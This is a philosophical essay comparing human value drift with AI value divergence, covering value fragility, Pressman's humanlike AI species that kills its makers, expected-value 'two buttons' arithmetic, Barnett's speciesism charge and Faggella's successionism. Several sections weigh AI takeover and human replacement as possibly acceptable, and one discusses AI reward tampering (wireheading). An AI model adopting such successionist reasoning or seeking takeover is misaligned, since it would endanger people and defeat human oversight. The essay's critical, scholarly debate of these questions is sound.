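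Hanson's definition has the advantage of treating adopted children as full heirs to their parents' culture, but it makes descent a matter of degree. An AI that inherited love, laughter and liberty would be a close descendant, while one that inherited only our arithmetic would be a very distant one. Whether an AI is our descendant in his sense therefore depends largely on how similar its values are to ours. If we instead count anything we make as our descendant, then a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips is our descendant too, and nobody thinks that makes it acceptable.

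### Benjamin Franklin and the criterion of improvement

Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that a good future would shock us, and he thinks it would disturb us because it was better. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin might be forward-looking enough to agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The past can shock us too. In the 16th century, people set cats on fire for entertainment, and a film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman as if it were nothing much.

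A change that disturbs us isn't necessarily an improvement. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of possible changes make things worse, so we can infer very little from our shock. People need a criterion to tell improvement from decay, and according to *Value is Fragile*, they always give up an old rule because of some higher rule they hold. A society that gives women the vote, for example, may be applying a standard of fairness that it already held. On this account, the human future can be very strange and still be good, because someone applied the criterion at each step. An AI without the criterion could change just as much, but nothing would make its changes improvements, and Yudkowsky calls the result "moral noise".

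This inheritance argument explains how he can welcome incomprehensible descendants but fear incomprehensible AIs. He wants to preserve a process in which each generation changes its values by standards it received from the one before, even though that process can lead to values very different from the original ones.

But human values also change because of conquest, plague, advertising and new ways of making a living, not only because people apply higher rules. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how anyone knows that Franklin would be horrified by our world because it has improved. Perhaps some of it is horrifying, and Franklin's moral thinking was better than ours.

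That question is harder than it looks, because a society whose values changed at random would also believe it had made progress. Suppose that in each century, society's answer to each of the 1,000 choices has a 5% chance of flipping, for no reason at all. The share of answers that people have in common with their ancestors *t* centuries earlier is then, on average,

½(1 + 0.9ᵗ).

People would share about 67% of their answers with ancestors ten centuries back, 86% with those three centuries back, and 95% with those one century back. Nothing would be guiding the change, but people looking back would see steady progress toward their own views, which they would consider correct. Their descendants ten centuries later would disagree with them about roughly 326 of the 1,000 choices, close to the 300 in our human future, and would see the same reassuring pattern.

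A better test is whether the *earlier* people would accept the change if they knew what the later people know. If Franklin agreed with us about women's rights after living in our time for a few years, that would be some evidence of improvement. If he understood us perfectly and still thought we were wrong, it would look more like drift. In an October 2026 post titled *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson similarly imagines giving elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and knowledge. If they came to share our attitudes, those attitudes might owe less to moral insight than to our circumstances.

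Yudkowsky once tried something like this test on himself by inventing a better world in which he would be as out of place as Franklin would be in ours. In that world, people hide the textbooks, and talking about science in public is taboo because it spoils the discovery for others. He had always loved the idea of science as public knowledge, but he started to think that maybe this world was right. He also found it so seductive that he had to work hard not to be drawn in. He may have found good reasons to change his mind or just gotten used to the idea, and it is often hard for the person whose mind is changing to tell which.

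Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit our metamorals, the standards by which we change our moral rules, as well as our morals. But metamorals change too. People who once settled moral questions by consulting scripture may now ask who gets hurt. Over a thousand years, our descendants might change both their rules and their standards for changing them. Each generation might approve of the next step, yet we would reject the last one however long they explained it to us. Approval at each step would then no longer guarantee anything we would recognize as improvement.

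### Fragility between humans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related problem in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky says that small errors in an AI's values could make the future worthless, but humans' values also differ. Carlsmith's general version of fragility concerns any two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after reflection, and A need not be an AI. It holds that a future optimized very hard for A's values will, by default, be worth little by B's.

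The usual argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure tends to become a bad one when people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases but disagree about extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and end up in different suburbs.

A small example shows how much depends on the extremes. Vera and Omar both care about pleasure and knowledge. If *p* is the share of the world's resources that goes to pleasure and *k* is the share that goes to knowledge, they score the result as follows:

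Vera: 0.51*p* + 0.49*k*

Omar: √(*pk*)

When resources are split evenly between pleasure and knowledge, both scores are 0.5. If a fifth of the resources is wasted, leaving 0.5 for pleasure and 0.3 for knowledge, Vera's score is 0.40 and Omar's is 0.39. They could live together for decades without noticing the difference. But if Vera optimizes the universe, she will put everything into pleasure, because she scores it slightly higher per unit, and Omar's score will be zero.

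Omar loses everything in Vera's universe because he thinks each good is worthless without the other, not because of the size of the difference between their values. If he added the two goods together, as Vera does, but with the weights reversed, he would lose only about 4% of his best possible score there. So fragility depends on the form of people's values, and Carlsmith says we need to know a lot more about when and why similar values diverge.

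He thinks some real people may be in this position. Several of his friends accept futures of endlessly repeated bliss, or lives in experience machines, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would empty it, even though the two groups often read the same blogs and argue in the same style. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so their goals conflict even when they have the same form.

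Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons why AIs in particular would go wrong. According to Soares, early AIs will be a mess of interconnected parts, and their goals will depend on how they happen to resolve the tensions between those parts. According to Yudkowsky, reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its values, so reflection can change them in almost any direction. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans, since we are also a mess of interconnected parts and reality doesn't correct our values either.

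If we follow this reasoning to the end, nobody can trust anyone else with the future. You couldn't even trust yourself, since your values might change slightly after you read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks plenty of humans would produce a much better universe than one full of paperclips. But he argues that anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to qualify the argument for fragility or add an empirical claim, such as that humans would mostly agree after reflection.

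If slight differences in values are enough to ruin a future, the human future, with its 300 disagreements, is probably ruined too. If they aren't, an AI whose values differ slightly from ours may not greatly endanger the value of the future. Yudkowsky can avoid this dilemma by saying that real AIs would differ from us far more than our descendants will. That may be true, but then he is no longer comparing descendants and AIs that disagree with us equally.

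### What might keep human drift within bounds

The best case for such a gap is biological. Every human generation starts again from newborn brains that evolution shaped, and culture can only build on those brains. Assuming 25 years per generation, a thousand years is only 40 generations, too few for natural selection to change human nature much. A critic of Hanson's at Econlib (2016) thinks he exaggerates how much humans have changed. A reader of Hanson's *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* pointed out that a Neolithic hunter-gatherer would find our world mostly incomprehensible but could still see families, love and beauty in it. He would see none of these in a world of empty, spotless houses run by a housekeeping AI.

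Biology can limit drift even if it doesn't prevent it. Suppose culture typically moves 1 unit in a random direction each generation. With nothing to pull it back, after 40 generations, or about a thousand years, it will typically be about √40, or 6.3, units from its starting point and still drifting. But if human nature undoes a tenth of the accumulated change each generation, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 units. An AI that copied its values directly into its successors might have nothing to pull it back, but it also might not drift at all.

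Biology is therefore a reason to expect human descendants to differ less from us, but it doesn't justify judging the same differences more leniently in humans than in AI. At most, 300 disagreements are less alarming in the human future because the next generation could come to agree with us again. That advantage disappears once people redesign their brains. As pointed out in a comment on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk*, value drift should worry us in both free AIs and humans. Since Yudkowsky hopes that people will eventually grow into something like Minds, he can't rely on human biology to limit that drift for long.

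Limits on power are another reason human disagreements have done less damage than fragility would predict. In the example, Vera ruins the world for Omar only because she controls all of it. If the law lets her move only a tenth of the resources from knowledge to pleasure, the split is 60 to 40, and Omar still gets 98% of his best possible score. Carlsmith suggests that alignment may depend less on getting values right than on keeping power balanced. People with different values have always lived together, partly because nobody could optimize everything.

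This protection depends on nobody, human or AI, gaining that sort of power. Descendants with superintelligent tools might optimize as hard as any AI, while AIs that kept each other in check might not optimize very hard. But Carlsmith warns that a balance of power isn't enough. A world where thousands of AIs compete to make staples and thumbtacks has no dictator, but it still contains nothing we want.

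### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thinks institutions matter more than values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine having to retire to another country. They would want low prices, people they liked and protection from theft, and they wouldn't choose by looking up a survey of its citizens' values. He thinks we will be in much the same position when robots become far more capable than humans. If the robots keep the peace with us through the same law they use among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy us a comfortable place to watch whatever they do.

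Hanson defends this further in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to Chalmers, who had argued that humans could not expect to survive long-term under an AI that was neutral about their existence. Hanson considers three reasons to fear strangers with different values: an instinct that people no longer need, the chance that richer strangers will outbid us, and the chance of war or theft. He points out that the problem of being outbid can get worse as values become more similar. Someone who wants a house by the sea is better off if rich neighbors prefer mountains. So an AI with no interest in beaches might leave more of them to us than our own descendants would.

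A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that adding people with different values to the world isn't necessarily bad for us, since otherwise ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. He doubted that he would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, even though he would have more relative power in the smaller population. He thought that adding AIs might not be bad for us either, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

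Law works well among people who disagree about a great deal, but whether it would protect humans among AIs depends on why it works. *Might Law Save Us From Uncaring AI?* describes a majority that enforces the law and could decide to crush the weak at any time. If general features of institutions stop it, humans are probably safe among robots. If the majority holds back because of human traits, such as empathy or conformity, we have much less reason to feel secure. Retirees today don't depend on law alone. They vote, their children work, and younger people expect to grow old, whereas an AI has no human children and will never be an old human.

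This is still the most useful reply for existing humans because it protects them directly, whatever anyone comes to value. It could protect them equally well against descendants or AIs with values they would find shocking. But it doesn't ensure that the rest of the future is any good. For example, people could have secure pensions for life while robots filled the galaxy with something worthless, such as staples.

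### Human futures that miss most of the value

We may also trust the human future too much. The changes we are proudest of may have been lucky, and if they were, we can't expect another thousand years of change to go equally well. In *No Easy Eutopia*, published by Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid moral catastrophes, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, often without anyone noticing they were wrong. They think the same is true today. The suffering of farmed animals may be so great that the world is no better overall than it was centuries ago.

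They ask how much of the best feasible future's value a future with no obvious disasters would have. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. They define amounts of value by gambles, with extinction at zero, so if a future has 1% of the value of the best one, we should give it up for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of the best one and extinction otherwise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the test case of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war is over and nature has recovered. They think it could still lose most of the value available. People might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and soon be outnumbered. They might let the first settlers claim the resources of other star systems. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would reach only one part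 in 20 billion of the best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. One Forethought model puts an upper limit on how good the future can be and counts good and bad things separately. On that model, a future isn't mostly great if even one unit of resources in 10²² goes toward bad things.

These results make it hard to accept the human future just because it is human. They also make keeping our present values look risky, and doing so for a thousand years might be no safer than letting them drift. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that society could preserve "early 21st century human" values and miss vast moral progress, or let its values drift until they were worthless.

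The difference between a human future and an AI future can still matter even if it is tiny compared with the value of the best possible future. Suppose the human future achieves a hundred-thousandth of that best possible value and the AI future achieves half as much as the human one. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future with such a small fraction as barren, since our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be such a future. For the people living in it, the difference between a flourishing world and a dull one would still be enormous.

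### Descent, similarity or the process of change

We can find out what the different attitudes to the two futures depend on by varying descent and process while holding the amount of disagreement fixed. All four populations in the table disagree with us on 300 of the 1,000 choices, and their disagreements are equally serious.

| Population | Descended from us by birth | How its values came to differ from ours |
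|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Yes | Centuries of argument and experience |
| Drugged | Yes | A chemical in the water changed everyone's brain in a week |
| Heirs | No, they are AIs | They began with our values and revised them by argument and experience |
| Misfires | No, they are AIs | An error in training |

Most people would presumably rather leave the world to the debaters than to the drugged, although both descend from us by birth. They would probably also prefer the heirs to the misfires, although both are AIs. Comparing the drugged with the heirs is more revealing. Anyone who thinks descent is what matters should choose the drugged. But if the worry is losing what humans have learned to value, the heirs seem the better choice, since they kept and used our standards.

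Similarity can explain these preferences if it means agreeing with what we *would* think after learning more, but not if it means agreeing with us now, because all four populations disagree with us equally. Suppose that 60% of the changes people make after long argument are improvements by that standard, but only 1% of accidental changes are. Of the 300 disagreements, the debaters would then be right on 180 and the drugged population on 3. We would have good reason to trust only the debaters, even though both populations would shock us equally.

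On this reading, which fits *Value is Fragile* best, process matters mainly as evidence. If we learned that the chemical had, by extraordinary coincidence, given everyone exactly the views the debaters reached, the quality of the future would give us no reason to prefer the debaters, though we might still object to the drugging. Descent matters even less. Human descent has been a good sign that the criterion was passed on, because until recently only humans could inherit it. Someone may also simply want there to be humans in the year 3000. That is a good wish, and coherent extrapolated volition would count it, but it doesn't follow from the complexity or fragility of value.

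These three standards lead to different conclusions about AI trained on human writing. Such an AI is our descendant by Hanson's broad definition, because it acquires a great deal of human culture. The standard of similarity depends on the AI's values, which we can't infer from the text it was trained on. A historian can understand the people who burned cats without wanting to burn one. If a model trained to be helpful ended up with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness, it would still be much closer to us than a paperclip maximizer. Whether that was close enough would depend on what the oddity was and how hard the model optimized.

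If what matters is how values change, training an AI on human writing is promising because that writing records both the values people have held and how they criticized and changed them. A model could learn from abolitionists how to argue that a familiar practice is wrong. But its developers can change its values through further training without giving it any reasons, which is more like altering people's values with a chemical in their water than persuading them with an argument. The model would count as an heir to humanity only if it used the standards it had learned and they continued to guide how it changed.

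*Humble Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that a superintelligence might preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity and so be among our "worthy descendants". For Yudkowsky, that would depend on what shaped the AI afterwards, and this is where he and Hanson disagree most. Hanson does think some drift is harmful. He believes that our own culture is drifting into dysfunction because too little competition now removes bad changes, and that fast-growing groups such as the Amish may replace it within a few centuries. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will select for more adaptive AI cultures, and worries that laws tying AI to human culture would prevent this.

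Hanson also has a criterion for good change, which is whether a culture can sustain itself and spread. AIs that met it would do well in competition whether or not they still cared about love, laughter or liberty. If caring about those things became a handicap, selection would tend to remove it, even from AIs that had begun as our closest heirs, and could do the same to our human descendants.

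## A humanlike AI species that kills its makers

Yudkowsky has summed up a good future as "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun." Like the longer list in *Value is Fragile*, the phrase doesn't mention humans. Pressman quotes it from an interview with Daniel Faggella, whose podcast asks what should come after humanity. The interview is probably *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, which The Trajectory released in January 2025.

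Yudkowsky's description also leaves out how these beings treat anyone else. Suppose that AIs that learned from human culture don't care enough about us and kill every human alive. They then settle the galaxies, where they make discoveries, play games and look after one another. By that description, this could still be a good future.

Pressman imagines an AI species that kills humanity but starts from a model of human culture, finds roughly the same things rewarding as humans do, and keeps seeking out new things to learn. He thinks this is likelier than it once seemed because different neural networks tend to learn similar representations of the world, though he concedes that networks with similar representations can still have different goals. He writes that deliberately bringing about the killing would be an atrocity and a deep betrayal of humanity. But he suggests that the successors' future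 might be worth 70% of what humans could have achieved, and he describes even that figure as biased in humans' favor.

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further, arguing that we should be indifferent to such a takeover because selection would eventually make human and machine minds alike anyway. Pressman doubts this, and expects human planners to bring about a different future than a random machine would.

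### The chance that successors would be worth having

Pressman divides Yudkowsky's description into parts and estimates how likely AI successors are to have each one. The last four parts are his reading of what fun requires.

| Quality | Pressman's estimate |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There is more than one of them | 90% |
| They care about each other, if they want to have fun | 99% |
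| They get bored | 90% |
| They don't wirehead | 80% |
| They keep learning actively | 90% |
| They feel that they choose freely | 50%, not counted |

His estimate of how likely the AIs are to be conscious depends on how people build them. He expects them to combine a neural network with a search procedure that looks ahead through possible actions. It seems to him that only the network could be conscious, so the more an AI relies on search, the less likely he thinks it is to be conscious.

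The estimate for caring is the least convincing. Pressman asks what human caring involves beyond regret at losing someone's labor, and the closest he can get is the thought that he will never talk to a dead friend again. But he doesn't argue that AIs would feel this. He argues that beings who enjoy fun would want to have it together, and would therefore treat their playmates well enough that they keep playing. This is a reason to expect some fairness among playmates, which is much less than love. It also wouldn't protect anyone the successors consider not worth playing with, and they may see humans that way.

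Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward signal instead of earning the reward. Pressman thinks a powerful planner that cared only about reward would do this, since tampering is nearly always easier than doing the work. But humans could plan to get heroin, and most don't, because they have learned in advance to fear it. An AI might learn a similar fear from early tasks in which cheating ruined its own longer plans. Pressman is also encouraged that the problem appears early, because he thinks developers will have to solve it before they can build capable general agents. But developers might solve it only well enough to sell the agents.

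Multiplying the six estimates he counts gives

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46.

Pressman leaves out free choice because he thinks a mind can do without a sense of free will as long as it doesn't feel trapped. But Yudkowsky's list includes choosing freely, and counting it would halve Pressman's result from 0.46 to 0.23. Pressman then lowers his 0.46 to about a third because he hasn't listed everything we might want.

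That adjustment leaves room for only three more qualities at 90% each. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky believes, there should be many more than three, and ten more would reduce the chance to 16%. But multiplying the estimates assumes the qualities are independent, and they probably aren't, because the same training on human culture could produce several of them. Depending on how strongly the qualities are correlated, Pressman's figures are compatible with any chance from about 29% to 79% that successors would have all six.

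Pressman also multiplies the chances of failure and gets about 1 in 2.5 million as his estimate for a paperclipper, an AI whose future contains nothing of value. He admits that this seems a little extreme. It is the chance that the successors lack *all six* qualities. But if value is fragile, a lack of consciousness may be enough to leave the future without value, and Pressman puts the chance that the successors lack consciousness at 20%.

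### Two buttons

Pressman then offers a choice between two buttons. Button one pauses AI development for 30 years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and ends industrial civilization. He assumes the survivors could never rebuild it because they wouldn't have easy access to fossil fuels. A fairly small population would live on Earth for tens of thousands of years and then die out. Button two goes ahead with AI, with a 10% chance that the successor species kills everyone and colonizes the universe.

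Let humanity's full potential be worth 1, and suppose that humanity achieves it unless one of these disasters happens. If we count only long-run value and treat the permanent collapse as worth roughly nothing, the buttons score

button one: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

button two: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97.

Treating the collapse as worth nothing is a fair approximation. Pressman calculates that a population the size of humanity's in 1600 would live a total of about 6 × 10¹⁴ person-years if it lasted a million years. He takes from Bostrom a lower bound of 10³⁴ person-years for a civilization that used all the resources within reach.

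Button two is also better for people alive today, so this example involves no tradeoff between their interests and the long-run future. It gives each of them a 10% chance of dying in the disaster, compared with about 14% for button one.

The numbers are open to question. A race to build AI might make nuclear war more likely than a pause would, and a pause postpones the danger from AI but may not remove it. Pressman asks readers to accept the numbers for the moment and argue about them separately, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what we value.

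He then says he would press button two if it created a recognizable successor species, but button one if button two would create a paperclipper instead. The calculation supports his first choice but not the second. If the successors are worthless, button two still scores 0.90, which beats button one's 0.85. Humanlike successors add 0.07 to this lead, and the remaining 0.05 comes from button two's lower chance of disaster. Button one would win only if the successors' future were worth less than −0.5, which might be true of a universe of torture but not of a universe of paperclips.

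### What else Pressman may be weighing

Pressman might mean that button two is certain to create a paperclipper. Button one would then score 0.85 and button two would score 0. But if button two were certain to create humanlike successors that killed everyone, it would score only 0.70, so he should still choose button one.

Or he may think that a paperclipper is more likely to kill us. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone, *q* the chance of a permanent collapse, and *s* the value of the successors' future. Button two is better whenever

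*p*(1 − *s*) < *q*.

If the successors are worthless and *q* is 15%, button two is better only if *p* is below 15%. So if a humanlike AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and an AI with alien goals had a 30% chance, Pressman would be right both times. This is probably the most charitable explanation, although he doesn't give the two kinds of AI different chances in his example.

Alien civilizations could also affect the comparison, because a paperclipper would take resources they might have used and a ruined humanity would not. If aliens would make up for more than a third of the value lost in a collapse, button one is better than a button that might create a paperclipper.

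Pressman may also care about humans in a way that the calculation leaves out. Suppose AI killing all humans is bad in itself, by an extra amount *E*. Button two then scores 0.97 − 0.1*E* with humanlike successors and 0.90 − 0.1*E* with worthless ones. Both of his choices are correct if *E* is between 0.5 and 1.2. But then killing humanity would be, in itself, at least half as bad as losing the entire future. It would be surprising for Pressman to give humans that much weight, since he says that calling a future worthless just because it has no humans is a sign of ideology.

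He may also have compared the two outcomes without weighting them by their probabilities. Murdered people and a universe of paperclips are obviously worse than a ruined humanity.

The formula also shows how high a risk of killing everyone a concern for long-run value could justify. If the successors are worth 70%, button two scores higher until the chance that AI kills everyone reaches 50%. Pressman doesn't propose taking that risk. He says that people generally aren't raw utilitarians, and that a successor shouldn't get away with offering a small percentage of what we want just because the universe is big. But he needs a reason other than the value of the future to reject a 49% chance that AI kills everyone.

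### Barnett's charge of speciesism

In 2025, Matthew Barnett argued that most people who want to delay AI for the sake of the long-run future rely on a preference for the human species. According to him, effective altruists usually argue that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value the future could have, so slightly reducing the risk matters much more than reaching utopia a little sooner. They also argue that delaying AI would reduce the risk.

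Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would leave nobody to build a civilization. But after an AI takeover there would still be a civilization, and its members might be just as capable of well-being as we are. The case for delay therefore also needs the premise that their civilization would be worth much less than ours. Barnett says effective altruists seldom defend this premise in print. Many of them think that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so they can't just assume that AIs wouldn't be conscious. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on valuing humanity as a genetic category.

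He thinks it would be a disaster for the people who died if AIs killed everyone. But he points out that AI might save many people alive today by speeding up medicine. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. With about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during the pause, or 8.3% of the world's population. The pause would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. To prevent more deaths than it led to, it would have to reduce the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year.

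The calculation assumes that AI would have prevented all those deaths from the first day, which is very optimistic. One of Barnett's critics also expected a pause to reduce the risk by well over one percentage point a year, which would make the same calculation favor pausing. Even so, Barnett is right that concern for existing people doesn't automatically support delay.

Barnett also describes a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone gets two brutal years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. He suspects most people would choose the first, and he is surely right. But that choice shows only that people care more about a century of happiness than about which species comes next. To test whether they care about the species at all, both futures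 would have to give everyone the same life.

### Replies to Barnett

One commenter accepted the charge and said he was happy to value human civilization above an AI civilization that had killed all of humanity. The complexity of value neither supports nor counts against this preference. Barnett asked whether the commenter cared more about the species or about the people alive now, and said his own sympathies were more with the people.

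The same commenter objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilization would be about as valuable as ours. Barnett answered that the uncertainty was symmetrical, since AIs might create more value than humans or less. But if value is fragile, someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals should expect a bad result. This argument can support delay without any preference for human bodies or genes, so Barnett's charge doesn't apply to Yudkowsky.

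Barnett's best answer is that future AIs won't have random goals, because people will shape those goals by training the AIs on human data. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a human future could also miss most of the available value, replacing it with an AI future would put less value at risk. Whether the AI future would be worse then depends on what the AIs value, and Barnett's critics had little evidence about that.

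Another reply was that we can judge a future only by our own values. Barnett asked whose values these were. He coined the word "shumanity" for the humans alive today, and said that shumanity and its particular values die out in the normal course of events. He wasn't convinced that replacement by AIs would be much worse. A critic replied that the next generation will share a huge fraction of our values because it shares our genes and culture. He also argued that we have obligations to future humans, much as we inherited obligations from the past, and have no right to trade away their influence to AIs. Those obligations would give us reason to favor human children even over equally good AIs, but the critic thought they were much weaker toward very distant generations.

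Barnett suggested that readers replace "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the usual argument is. But this confuses the people whose values set the standard (specifiers) with those whose lives have value by that standard (bearers). A North American who judges futures by her own values may want everyone to flourish. Similarly, a standard based on human values need not give humans a special place.

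### Cosmopolitan values

Soares makes this point in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange minds having their own sort of fun, but he thinks caring about such minds is itself a human value. He compares a wish for vanilla ice cream with a wish for everyone to have ice cream they enjoy. He wants AIs to share the second kind of wish. Critics hear him as demanding the first kind, and he thinks they wrongly expect every intelligent mind to have the second.

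In one of his parables, space-traveling humans meet drones that serve an ant queen. The drones say they would love to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. When the humans suggest that sentient beings naturally respect each other, the drones answer that the queen is sentient, but that this respect is "a you thing." So a mind can be conscious and enjoy its life without caring what happens to anyone else.

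Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They call the killing of humanity a tragedy in its own right. They argue that the future would probably also be empty, because a superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would be unlikely to want galaxies full of flourishing minds. They call the problem a cosmic paradox of tolerance. People who want a universe of many different civilizations can't hand it over to a mind that doesn't want this, because that mind would use its head start to prevent the others from existing. They say we might one day create some minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, provided those minds can't kill their neighbors.

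Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see no real conflict between protecting people alive today and wanting a good future for every kind of mind, since backing off from superintelligence would serve both aims. But that conclusion depends on their prediction about the future. The AI successors Pressman describes wouldn't leave the universe empty, and by his estimates backing off is the more dangerous choice. If he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares can still object to the killing, but they can't say the future would be worthless.

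But the killing gives some evidence about the future. Pressman's estimates are for AI successors in general, while button two requires an estimate for successors that have killed everyone. Suppose half of humanlike AIs care about all sentient beings and half care only about their own kind, and that 1% of the first group and 20% of the second would kill humanity. If a humanlike AI did kill us, the chance that it cared about all sentient beings would be only about 5%. It would therefore be more likely than other AIs to kill any aliens it met, or to mistreat weaker minds it made, so 70% may be too generous.

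Pressman could reply that many human conquerors loved their children, and that their descendants wrote great music and campaigned against slavery. This is a good reply, because people can treat outsiders terribly and still build a society worth having, although a massacre makes that less likely.

### The wrong of killing

We can separate the killing from its effect on the future by supposing that the killers have every quality we could want, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The qualities that would make him more willing to accept AI successors include consciousness, distinct individuality, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. He worries that if human art comes mostly from a drive to impress others, AIs without that drive might not make any. But even if AIs had all these qualities, something would still bother him.

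In Alexander's thought experiment, scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. If we found a clever way to defeat them, should we use it? Alexander bets that even Larry Page would say yes, though Page, a co-founder of Google, once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

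Alexander argues that rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the merits of whoever wants to violate them. He says it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. These rights don't depend on human superiority, and a peaceful AI civilization would have the same right to resist human invaders.

They don't depend on the complexity of value either. An AI might need a lot of information to apply the rule "don't kill people who want to live", but the rule would be just as binding if everything else people valued fit into one short formula. A hedonist who accepted the rule could resist the alien fleet as firmly as Yudkowsky would.

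The complexity and fragility of value are reasons to object to a different future, in which an AI leaves humans alone until the last of them dies peacefully, after a long life and with no wish for children, and then turns the galaxy into paperclips. This AI doesn't break the rule against killing, but nearly all value is lost. Pressman's successors did break that rule by killing us, but complexity and fragility give no reason to call their civilization worthless if it has all the right qualities.

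A future that began with murder is probably worse by the standard Yudkowsky uses, because human values include a horror of murder. But this doesn't follow from the complexity of value, because people would have that horror even if their other values were very simple.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doesn't separate the question of whether a future without humans could be good from the question of whether it would be wrong to kill us. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he asks whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. He says that humans succeeded earlier species and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks only humans can make the future good, but it doesn't justify the killing, just as the fact that a victim would have died someday doesn't excuse a murder.

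The rule that should have protected humans also stops favoring them once the killing is over. Suppose one astronaut survives and finds a switch that would destroy every AI. If the AIs are still hunting her, the rule lets her use it to defend herself. But if they have lost interest in her, and nearly all of them came into existence after the massacre, the rule forbids her to use it, because doing so would save nobody and kill billions of innocent minds.

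Adding up the harms of the massacre isn't enough to express why it is wrong. If eight billion people each lose 40 years, the total is 3.2 × 10¹¹ years of life, or about 3 parts in 10²³ of Bostrom's lower bound for the future. A loss that small would make no practical difference to the sum. The objection to killing matters only if it limits what anyone may do to increase the total, as McMahan's constraint does.

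Such a limit clearly forbids AIs from killing humanity and engineers from building AIs to do so. It is less clear whether it forbids pressing Pressman's button, since the people who press it don't want anyone to die. We let other people expose us to small risks whenever we cross a road, but few of us would let a stranger expose us to a one-in-ten chance of death unless the alternative was worse. The alternative is worse on Pressman's numbers, but most of the people at risk have never heard of the choice.

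## A voluntary handover to AI successors

Pressing Pressman's button would put billions of people at risk without asking them. Suppose instead that everyone has a say and agrees. Humanity builds AIs that are conscious and curious, choose freely, care about each other, and meet every other condition on the complexity-of-value list, however long it turns out to be. Then people stop having children. Everyone alive lives as long as they want to, and after the last of them dies, the AIs have the universe to themselves.

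As with Shiller's peaceful extinction, the rule against killing doesn't forbid this. *U*₁ counts only qualities, so it gives no reason to object. More surprisingly, *U*₂ doesn't either. If everybody is content with artificial heirs, *H*, the share of existing humans who live on in the way they want, is as high in this future as in one full of human children. To object, we need another term:

*U*₄(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) + *w* · *H*(*x*) + *s* · *D*(*x*),

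where *D*(*x*) is 1 if there are still humans after the present generation has died and 0 if there aren't, and *s* is how much that matters. Human values could be extremely complex and fragile even if *s* were zero.

### Faggella's worthy successor

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name *successionism* to the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella has probably done more than anyone to develop it. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them.

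In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended, reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that people came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

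The others disagreed about what should happen to humans. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Torres (2026) complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term hides a large group who reject purely artificial successors but still want transformed humans to replace our species. Nora's neighbor, who wants to stay as he is, would have reason to worry about both groups.

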